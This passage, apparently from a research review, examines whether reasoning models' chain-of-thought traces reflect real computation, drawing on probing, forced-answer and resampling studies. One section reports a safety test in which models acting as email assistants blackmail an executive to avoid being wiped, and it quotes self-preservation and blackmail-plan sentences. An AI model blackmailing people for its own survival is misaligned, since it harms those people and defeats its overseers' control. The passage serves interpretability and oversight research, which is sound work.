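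The objection is clearly right at the start of the trace. Qwen3-14B answers half of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly with no reasoning at all, which is far above chance and comes from what it learned in training. Datta and colleagues describe an answer that never changes as fixed from the earliest stages. But the record would look the same if the model made an informed guess, then worked the problem properly and reached the same answer, in which case the reasoning would not have been wasted.

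Cutting a trace and closing it is a documented way to run Qwen3 under a token limit, so at least that model family is meant to handle the procedure. When Carlon and colleagues applied their method to finished traces, they recovered the model's natural answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases. This shows that the method works at the end of a trace, but the test is easy because a finished trace usually contains its answer in writing. It doesn't show whether the method works on a trace cut in the middle.

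In a further test, the model wrote a short answer freely after the cut, instead of having the options ranked by probability. For ordinary Qwen3-14B traces cut at 512 tokens, accuracy was 59.1% with the free answer and 59.7% with the ranking. The forced answer is therefore not an artefact of making the model pick from a list, though it may still be a guess.

A model's confidence distinguishes guesses from decisions better than its top option, which can be the same in both cases. In the same paper, Carlon and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, which have low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings. They compared completed low- and medium-effort traces with high-effort traces on the same questions, cut to the same length. After the completed traces, the model was almost certain of a wrong answer in 20.9% to 36.0% of cases, depending on the model, test and setting,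 giving the correct option a probability below one in ten thousand. After the cut high-effort traces, this happened in 0.2% to 11.7% of cases. The effort settings themselves may explain part of the gap, but it fits the idea that a model often only leans towards an answer after an unfinished trace and commits to one after a finished trace.

Another way to test whether the model has already settled on an answer is to let it continue reasoning from the cut and see which answer it reaches. Carlon and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in a wrong answer. Forced to answer at the cut, the model was right 20.0% to 30.1% of the time across conditions. With a long continuation, it was right 26.5% to 38.2% of the time and returned to the original wrong answer in 35.8% to 55.8% of cases. So even on traces that had ended in a wrong answer, the final answer was often not settled at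 the cut. The model had already failed these hard questions, and its answers to easier ones are probably more settled.

Forcing can also understate what a model could do with the same amount of text. When low- or medium-effort gpt-oss traces ended, their answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers forced from high-effort traces at the same length. When Carlon and colleagues compared traces at 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from pairs in which the lower-effort trace had finished and the high-effort one had not. Where both were still running, the differences were small and mixed, so the gap is not evidence that the high-effort reasoning was worse up to that point. The high-effort trace was cut off before it finished, and with more time it could be the more accurate of the two.

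The same paper tested whether a model can plan for a cut it knows about. A prompt that announced a token limit shortened Qwen3-14B's traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. On MMLU-Pro, the median length stayed between 881 and 929 tokens whether the announced limit was 512 or 16,384. Accuracy at any given cut barely changed, but a plain instruction to reason concisely and reach a usable answer quickly raised accuracy at the 512-token cut from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from traces that finished sooner. Among pairs where neither trace had finished, the gain was still 2.7 points, so the instruction also changed what the unfinished traces contained.

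If the forced answer is right at token 512 and never changes again, the rest of that trace was redundant in the sense that stopping at 512 would have given the same result, whether or not the model had already decided on that answer. If the forced answer is wrong at 512, the problem may still not need a longer trace, because a model that had set out to write only 512 tokens might have used them differently.

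## Reading the answer from the model's activations

A forced answer shows what a model outputs when interrupted, and the interruption may change the result. An answer probe reads the activations the model computes as it writes, so it can give a reading at every token without interrupting the model. However, researchers have to train the probe first, and its readings are harder to interpret than an answer the model gave.

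### Training a probe

Boppana and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 5,280 multiple-choice questions and saved the activations of every layer at every token. They labelled each trace with the letter the model finally chose, whether or not it was correct. To train a probe, they cut each trace at a random point, gave the probe only the activations before the cut, and adjusted its weights to raise the probability it assigned to the label. They held back 528 questions for testing. On a new question, the probe takes the activations up to any position and returns a probability for each of the four options.

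The random cuts matter because a finished trace usually states its answer. A probe trained only on complete traces could learn to find that statement and would be useless at earlier points. With random cuts, many training examples end before the answer is clear, and the probe does best on these by matching its probabilities to how often such beginnings lead to each letter. A reading of 70% for option B is therefore a forecast of the model's final answer, not a direct measurement of how strongly the model favours B at that moment, although the two may be close.

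The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the activations at a single token by a set of learned weights to get a score for each option. On DeepSeek-R1, a linear probe matched the model's final answer 31.85% of the time, averaged over all positions, when chance was about 28%. An attention probe, which uses every token so far, reached 87.98% with the same training settings. In its basic form, it scores the activations $h_i$ of each token against a learned vector $q$, turns the scores into weights, and classifies the weighted average:

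$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad \bar{h} = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(W\bar{h})$$

Boppana and colleagues think the linear probe fails because the model doesn't keep its current answer in the activations of every token. A comma in the middle of a calculation, for example, may carry almost no information about the answer. If one token among 1,000 scores 10 and the others score 0, an attention probe gives that token 96% of the weight, so it can still use the token hundreds of tokens later.

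They also trained an attention probe on random labels, which scored 28.24%, and took this as evidence that their real probe reads information out of the model instead of working out the answers itself. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because random labels have no pattern that carries over to new questions, so any probe trained on them would score at chance.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the "logit lens" instead of a probe of this kind. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers, as if the network stopped there. The paper tracks the probability of the correct answer after each step, so it can't show a model settling on a wrong one. A second technique, which has the model itself decode the activations, agreed with the logit lens on about three-quarters of the steps. In almost all of the remaining steps, only the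 second technique found the answer, so the logit lens is more likely to miss an answer than to detect one that isn't there.

Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to predict the stage of the trace (no guess yet, an intermediate guess, or the final guess) instead of the answer, so the probes don't need a fixed list of answer options. Stopping where the probe predicted the final guess shortened the trace by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

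### Easy questions and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues tested their probe on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b and compared it with forced answers and a monitor. They used two tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and many of the questions mainly need recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 of the hardest GPQA questions, and the study used 157 of them. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or answered "N/A".

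On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers matched the model's final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaged the difference between the curves' slopes.

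| Model | Test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the probe stayed at 90% throughout while the monitor climbed from 50% to 90%, the slopes would differ by 0.4. The difference in slopes is roughly how much the gap narrows over the trace. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor, the difference would be 0, even though the monitor was less accurate throughout.

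The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap on the harder test is about half as large as on the easier one, so its traces on hard questions still lag behind its activations.

The comparison has two possible problems. First, Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on MMLU-Redux and applied it to GPQA-Diamond without further training. Its average accuracy there was 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b, and a probe that transfers badly could miss an answer that was already present. This is unlikely for DeepSeek-R1, because forced answers need no training and give nearly the same result. Second, the monitor's instructions told it not to solve the question, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. With less cautious instructions, it would probably have found the answer sooner and narrowed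 the gap. But the monitor had the same instructions on GPQA-Diamond and did about as well as the probe there, so they can't explain the difference between the two tests.

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux experiment on four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The best probe's average accuracy rose with model size, from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64.5% at 7 billion, 71.8% at 14 billion and 73.4% at 32 billion. It was 88.0% for the full model, which has 671 billion. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models can recall more of the answers, while smaller ones have to work them out in writing.

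This is plausible, but part of the trend may come from the probes. For the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models, probe training succeeded at some layers and failed at others, which Boppana and colleagues think may be due to unstable training. If so, a better-trained probe might find the answer earlier in those models too.

### When the model reconsiders

If the probe is already highly confident in an answer, phrases like "wait, let me reconsider" could be habits that don't reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every step that contained an inflection point, which they define as a backtrack, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout 215 of 522 traces. These traces had 0.020 inflection points per step, against 0.045 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b,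 the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but the rates don't support it. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038 inflection points per step, which implies that about 28% of all steps, and about 15% of all inflection points, came from traces where the probe never dropped below 90%. For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives about 10% of inflection points. Most inflection points do come from other traces, but an overseer can't tell from a single "wait" which kind of trace it is in.

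The comparison also doesn't separate the probe's confidence from question difficulty. Questions on which the probe is confident from the start are probably easier, and a model has less reason to backtrack on an easy question. A lower backtracking rate on those questions fits the idea that the model backtracks when it is unsure, but it doesn't show that any particular backtrack changed the model's internal state.

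To test this more directly, Boppana and colleagues checked whether inflection points occurred within ten steps of a jump in the probe's reading, defined as a change of at least 20 points in its top probability between two steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the results depended on the test, and changing the window or the size of the jump changed the trends substantially. They conclude that inflection points and jumps have no consistent local relationship.

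Two of their examples show how much individual traces can differ. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave one option over 90% before the reasoning began, and its prediction didn't change as the model went through all four options three times. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3, the probe reached 90% for an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Stopping that trace when the probe reached 90% would have given the wrong answer.

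### Stopping at a threshold

Cases like the Python question are rare enough that the probe can help decide when to stop a trace. On DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence closely matched how often it was right. Boppana and colleagues simulated stopping each trace as soon as the probe's confidence in its top option passed a threshold, and took that option as the answer.

| Test | Threshold | Share of original accuracy kept | Tokens saved |
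|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 95% | 97% | 68% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 97% | 50% |

The abstract reports different savings, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. It gives no accuracy threshold, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

A model that scored 80% would drop to about 78% if it kept 97% of its original accuracy. This loss is modest, but someone who sets the threshold in advance may do slightly worse, since these figures seem to come from curves plotted on the test questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the probe was well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, so a threshold that works on one kind of question may be too low on another.

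### Before the trace, or only at the end

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that a model's answer can often be read from its activations before it writes the first word of reasoning. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, that were trained to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning traces. The models answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks, such as spotting anachronisms or judging whether a statement about sport is plausible.

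Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the average over questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average over those it answered "yes":

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its activations and $w$. This linear probe reads a single token, yet it works well because it always reads the same token, whereas the linear probe on DeepSeek-R1 had to use the same weights at every position in a long trace.

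Cox and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table averages their results over the five models. The last column shows what happened when they took questions the model had got right and replaced its reasoning with a subtly wrong version that implied the opposite answer.

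| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Probe AUC before the trace | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 18% |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.996 | 68% |
| Sport | +9.4 points | 0.910 | 36% |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.748 | 32% |

The answer is least readable on logical deduction, where the models gain most from reasoning. Cox and colleagues describe this as a general relationship, but sport is somewhat of an exception, because reasoning helps almost as much there and the answer is still mostly readable in advance. The anachronisms row matters more, because the probe predicts the answer almost perfectly before the trace, yet the models abandon that answer about two-thirds of the time when given contrary reasoning. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly".

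Cox and colleagues also tried to show that the direction $w$ helps cause the answer. While the model wrote, they added a multiple of $w$ to its activations at every token, which flipped answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. When pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. But they also applied the push at the tokens where the model writes its answer, and they acknowledge that this may have tilted the final choice directly instead of changing an earlier decision.

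Another worry is that the steering may have damaged the models' reasoning. Cox and colleagues argue against this by pointing to coherent but false justifications like the one about Messi. But in a sample of 200 flipped answers, a judge model classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

The results were much weaker for gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model. The probe's AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace.

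*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of an answer that isn't readable until late. The paper trains a small adapter to predict the final answer from the activations at any one token. One of its 12 tasks is parity, which asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. As Qwen3-32B worked through the sequence, the adapter's accuracy was still 51% after the second-to-last digit, then jumped to 94% after the last. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the model could in principle have computed the answer in advance, but its accuracy without reasoning is close to chance.

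On commonsense questions and MMLU, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rose in the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan, because the early readings were less accurate than the model's answers when it was asked to skip the reasoning. That doesn't quite follow, because the probe may be missing some of the information in the activations. It reads one layer at one token, whereas the model uses all its layers and the whole prompt when it answers directly.

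Even a rough early reading from the probe can be useful for deciding when to skip the trace. In one experiment, the model skipped it altogether when the probe was very confident in the first five tokens. At the stricter of two confidence thresholds, Qwen3-32B skipped 16.2% of traces on the commonsense questions, 12.4% on MMLU and none on parity, with an average accuracy loss of 0.03 across all tasks.

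They also asked whether activations at the start of a trace could predict its length. The prediction worked for parity, but only because the trace grows with the length of the input, which is available to the model from the start. A probe can thus succeed by detecting a feature of the question that correlates with what researchers want to measure.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) controls for this by training a classifier on the words of the input alone. Qwen3-8B was given part of a group conversation and had to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Silence is right about 87% of the time, so a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting it. The paper therefore also reports AUC. The table shows how well its linear probe predicted the model's decision at different points.

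| Point in the trace | Probe AUC |
|---|---|
| Input words only, no activations | 0.631 |
| Before the trace | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the trace | 0.976 |

For at least three-quarters of the trace, the activations predict the decision almost no better than the words of the conversation do. In a version of the model that Mendi and Bent trained to decide without reasoning, the decision was readable from the prompt with an AUC of 0.997. The same architecture can therefore represent the decision early, so the late rise in the reasoning version is unlikely to be a failure of the method.

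By the end of the trace, the model has already written its argument, so the probe behind the last figure may be detecting the written conclusion. The experiment used 196 examples and probed only four positions within the trace, so the decision could have formed anywhere in the last quarter. It also used shortened conversations. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest signal before the trace, and a probe trained on the short versions performed close to chance on the full ones.

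### The final answer or the next word

A trace that weighs several options has to name them, and just before it names one, the activations must contain the information needed to write that name. If that option is also the final answer, a probe can score well by detecting the next word, without detecting any decision.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) controlled for this using a synthetic task in which the model has to work out which of several named candidates is correct. In each response, they found the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, and kept only the cases where it had not yet named the right one. They then trained two small probes of the same kind on the activations at that token, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and the other to predict its final answer.

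| Model | Next candidate named (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

Chance is higher for the next name because that name is always a wrong candidate, so there is one fewer option. For Qwen3.5-4B, subtracting chance from the score for each target and taking the difference gives (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The probe predicted the next name well, but it predicted the final answer only slightly better than chance.

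The probe could read the final answer only in the last few tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, and it fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

A probe could also score low because it isn't sensitive enough. To check, they added an artificial signal for the right candidate to the activations. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy on the final answer rose from 22.1% to 31.7%. So the probe can detect a signal of this form, but the model might represent its answer in another form that the probe can't detect.

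The result doesn't hold in every setting. Han, Kim and Jeon also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, with its reasoning mode switched on and an attention probe that used the whole trace so far, like the one Boppana and colleagues trained. They tested only positions where the next option the model named differed from its final answer. The probe beat its baseline by 62.8 points when predicting the final answer and by 23.0 points when predicting the next option.

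Further results suggest that this probe detects a real signal. It beat its baseline on the final answer by 40.2 points even at positions before the model had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. The result on these questions is much stronger evidence than the random-label check that the probe reads the model's answer rather than solving the question itself. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace, making it easier to predict than the next option, which keeps changing.

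The model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal isn't known. Han, Kim and Jeon tried to separate the model from the task by testing two models on both tasks. On the synthetic task, the probes for the next name didn't train reliably and gave no usable results. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 35.6 points at one layer. They treat this result as exploratory because some of the training checks failed. Since the same model shows opposite orders on the two tasks, the model alone probably isn't the cause.

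One explanation they did not test is that the synthetic task resembles parity. Llama-3.1-8B scores at chance on it when it answers without reasoning, so midway through its reasoning there may be no final answer to read yet. On MMLU, a model can often answer before it has written anything, so there is already an answer for a probe to read.

### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that the answer can be extracted from the activations, but how much this means depends on the baseline the probe beats. The weakest baseline is always guessing the most common letter. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the input text, as in *Why2Speak*, shows what the activations add to the question itself. In a trace that names its options, a second probe for the next option named shows whether the first is merely detecting the next word. Boppana and colleagues ran neither the text-only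 classifier nor the second probe. The Qwen3-8B experiment used a similar probe on similar questions, and its result makes it less likely that the next word explains their findings on MMLU-Redux.

A well-calibrated probe can also make predictions about new traces from the same model and the same kind of question. That is enough to save tokens, which only requires that the predicted answer usually match the one the model would have reached.

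A confident early probe reading isn't enough to conclude that the model had settled on its answer. Suppose that 100 traces look the same to the probe at their midpoint, and 95 of them end on option B while 5 switch to something else. A perfectly calibrated probe gives B 95% in all 100 cases, including the 5 where the second half of the trace changed the answer. Those traces are few, but they may be the ones in which a check caught an error.

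Even if a probe can accurately read the answer from the activations, the model may not use that information. In an exploratory experiment, Han, Kim and Jeon replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The next name switched to the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. Activations that strongly affect the next word may therefore have little effect on the final answer. An attempt to change the answer by steering the activations failed its preliminary check, so it gave no evidence either way.

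A failed probe shows even less, because the probe itself may have caused the failure. When Boppana and colleagues tried nine combinations of training settings on the same activations, the best layer's accuracy ranged from 25% to 88%. Han, Kim and Jeon tried to reproduce the early readings on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, but their probe used only the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the trace, its accuracy was 29.4%, barely above the 26.7% from guessing the most common letter. An attention probe that used the whole trace might have been more accurate.

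Performative reasoning, as Boppana and colleagues define it, requires only that the model's internal state already strongly favours one answer. A calibrated probe reading of 95% is reasonable evidence for that. The word "performative" also suggests that the remaining text had no influence on the result. A probe can't establish this because it never changes the text. To test it, researchers would have to remove or alter the later steps and check whether the answer changes.

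## Testing whether the later steps change the answer

In the problem about the hall with 39 broken seats, the check in step 5 found no error, but it might have caught one if step 2 had contained a slip. An early settling point shows that the answer stayed the same for the rest of one trace, but it doesn't rule out that the later text could have changed it.

Researchers have tested whether later steps change the answer by cutting traces at a step, damaging a step while leaving the rest in place, and having the model regenerate the rest of the trace many times. These experiments can give different results for the same step because each leaves the model with different text to work from.

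### Resampling a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's effect by resampling, which means letting the model write the rest of the trace again from a chosen point. The model picks its words partly by chance, so each continuation differs. For a sentence $S_i$ in a finished trace, the method works as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before $S_i$ and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation starts with some new sentence $T_i$ in place of $S_i$.
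2. Cut the trace just after $S_i$ and let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, drop the continuations in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. A separate model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity is below the median for the data, about 0.8.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

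$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer without the sentence, $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer with it, and the sum runs over all possible answers $a$.

Suppose 100 continuations with a step give answer B 90 times and C 10 times, while 100 without it give B 60 times and C 40 times. The step's importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The 30-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so 100 continuations on each side are enough to detect it. A 5-point gap would be hard to tell from noise.

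Now suppose that in 50 of the 100 continuations without the step, the model immediately restated it, and 45 of those ended on B. The other 50 ended on B only 15 times. The filter in the third stage removes the restatements, so the comparison is 90% with the step against 30% without it, and the importance rises to about 1.03. Without the filter, the step would seem less than a third as important. The importance doesn't show whether the step moved the model towards the right answer or away from it.

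Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one right and one wrong trace for each. In these 20 traces, planning and backtracking sentences were more important by this measure than calculations and recalled facts. With forced answers, calculations caused the largest shifts instead.

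One of their traces shows why. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model turned to converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal this change, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

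The calculations after sentence 13 have low importance if the model would do them in almost any continuation, but it still needs them to reach 19. Low importance for each later step therefore doesn't mean the model could skip them all, because resampling compares one continuation with others, not with stopping.

The scores also leave out the end of each trace, because Bogdan and colleagues analysed only the sentences before the point at which more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Later steps can have almost no importance by this measure. The 98% rule is also a useful way to mark when the answer has settled, since the model always gets to finish its reasoning. But the continuations may contain checks of their own, so the rule shows only that the answer doesn't depend on which text comes next. To show that the later text in a given trace is unnecessary, a researcher would also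 need the model to give the same answer when forced to answer at that point.

### When a removed step comes back

Removing a sentence once may not remove its content. A model that has lost "let me check the multiplication" may write it three sentences later, and the final answers will then look the same with or without it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by removing the content repeatedly. They resample from the sentence, search the new continuation for the closest match and, if one is similar enough, resample again from there. The number of rounds that the content survives is its resilience. They then calculate importance using only continuations in which the content never reappears:

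$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

They tried this on a safety test in which a model, working as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled each sentence 100 times. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of removal, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. With a single removal, every kind of sentence had looked about equally important.

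Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding. They don't claim that the models lack a self-preservation motive, because one could act inside the network without appearing in the text.

The high score for plans is hard to interpret because a plan sentence is almost bound to score high. A continuation that never includes anything like "send Kyle an email threatening to expose his affair" is unlikely to end in blackmail. The same would apply to "So the answer is 369" in a maths trace. The refined measure is more informative about steps that don't state the outcome.

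Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the traces. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other traces, had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences the model produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail entirely. An experimenter who edits a trace by hand may therefore wrongly conclude that the text has no influence, when the result applies only to text the model would not have written.

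The main drawback of resampling is how much computation it takes. The average trace in the *Thought Anchors* data had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If continuations average about half the length of the trace, running 100 from each sentence takes roughly 30 million tokens, about 7,200 times as many as the original trace. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

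### Damaging or cutting the later text

Damaging a step and forcing an answer is much cheaper. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this approach to trace how the influence of steps changes along a chain. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the right answer's score stayed ahead of its closest rival. If $LD$ is that lead, adjusted for the typical spread of the model's scores, the loss is

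$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

A lead that falls from 4 to 1 is a loss of 75%. The "reasoning horizon" is the step, excluding the first, whose corruption causes the largest average loss. Ye and colleagues place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and conclude that the text after it has little influence, or even a harmful one.

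The detailed results fit this range poorly. Across three models and three tasks, the horizon falls between 63% and 100% of the way through the chain, based on the chain lengths listed with the results. Only three of the nine cases are inside the stated range. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps that could be idle.

A further problem, which they acknowledge, is that corrupting step 5 also removes steps 6 onward, so a small loss may mean only that steps 1 to 4 were enough. The models were also small (6.7 to 9 billion parameters) and not trained to write long traces, and the chains had at most 16 steps. The results are therefore weak evidence for a general horizon in reasoning models.

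Scalena and colleagues give better evidence for such models, using gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in its top answer, so the commitment boundary is

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so it tends to jump in one sentence. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The experiments excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so immediate answers don't explain these early boundaries.

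To test the text on each side of the boundary, one experiment changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME by up to 5 in either direction. The table shows how often the forced answer still matched the original one.

| Share of numbers changed | Text up to the boundary only, with changes there | Whole trace, with changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
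| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased toward their conclusion that the later text has little or no influence. When they damaged the later text, the model could still use the intact derivation. When they damaged the derivation, they had also removed the later text, so no later check could repair the error. A fairer test would damage the derivation and keep the later text. The 72% figure also means that changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the later text has some effect. Some of these changes probably come from the model copying a damaged restatement of its own answer.

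Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless. It may help calibrate the model's confidence or support later turns of a conversation, and it may matter when the model samples its words instead of always picking the most likely one.

The sudden jump may also come partly from forcing answers. Macar and colleagues collected traces in which a model had reached a wrong answer because of a hint in the question that the trace never mentioned. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of such a trace, and let it continue. As they included more of the trace, the share of continuations ending on the hinted answer usually rose gradually. A forced answer can change suddenly when the last necessary calculation appears in the trace, even if the chance of reaching that answer has been rising for a long time. The two studies used different models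 and tasks, so this is only a possible explanation.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares the answers a model gives when the same trace is cut at different steps. It looks for steps where the model's internal reading of the right answer disagrees with what the text has stated so far. In "confabulated" steps the reading barely changes, which the paper takes to mean that the model has already committed. In "hidden reasoning" steps the reading shifts sharply without a matching change in the text. The experiment cuts the trace at one of these steps and forces an answer, then does the same at a step one or two places away and at a random step. It uses only traces with a single kind of mismatch, from eight models on seven tests.

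| Kind of step | Traces | Accuracy compared with cutting at a nearby step | Accuracy compared with cutting at a random step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated | 2,088 | +2.8 points | +7.8 points |
| Hidden reasoning | 410 | +4.6 points | +16.1 points |

The paper concludes from the first row that confabulated steps are unnecessary. But each comparison is between two cut traces, so the gain doesn't show that cutting improves on letting the model finish. The experiment also cuts each trace at the confabulated step where the internal reading gives the right answer its highest probability. Cutting there should do better than cutting at a random point, which will often come before the model has worked out the answer.

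The nearby step is a better control, and the effect measured against it depends on the task. The effect was 8.0 points on a logical deduction test and 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro, but almost exactly zero on MATH-500 and GPQA. On tasks that need a lot of calculation, there is no sign that confabulated steps are safer places to cut than nearby steps.

The second row is ambiguous. The paper predicted that cutting at a hidden-reasoning step would lower accuracy, because the model would lose a computation it still needed. Accuracy rose instead, and the paper suggests that a sharp shift marks the moment when the model finishes committing to an answer.

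In a follow-up on 73 traces, cuts just before the shift did 2.7 points worse than cuts nearby, a difference well within the noise, while cuts just after it did 13.7 points better. The paper presents this as support for its suggestion, but the same result would appear if the text written during the shift helped produce the answer. The follow-up is too small to settle which explanation is right.

### Backup steps

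In another experiment, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* replaces one confabulated step in the full trace with text of the same length from a different problem. Across 1,733 traces, this changed accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points and replacing a random step lowered it by 2.1. The paper concludes that the model ignores the confabulated steps.

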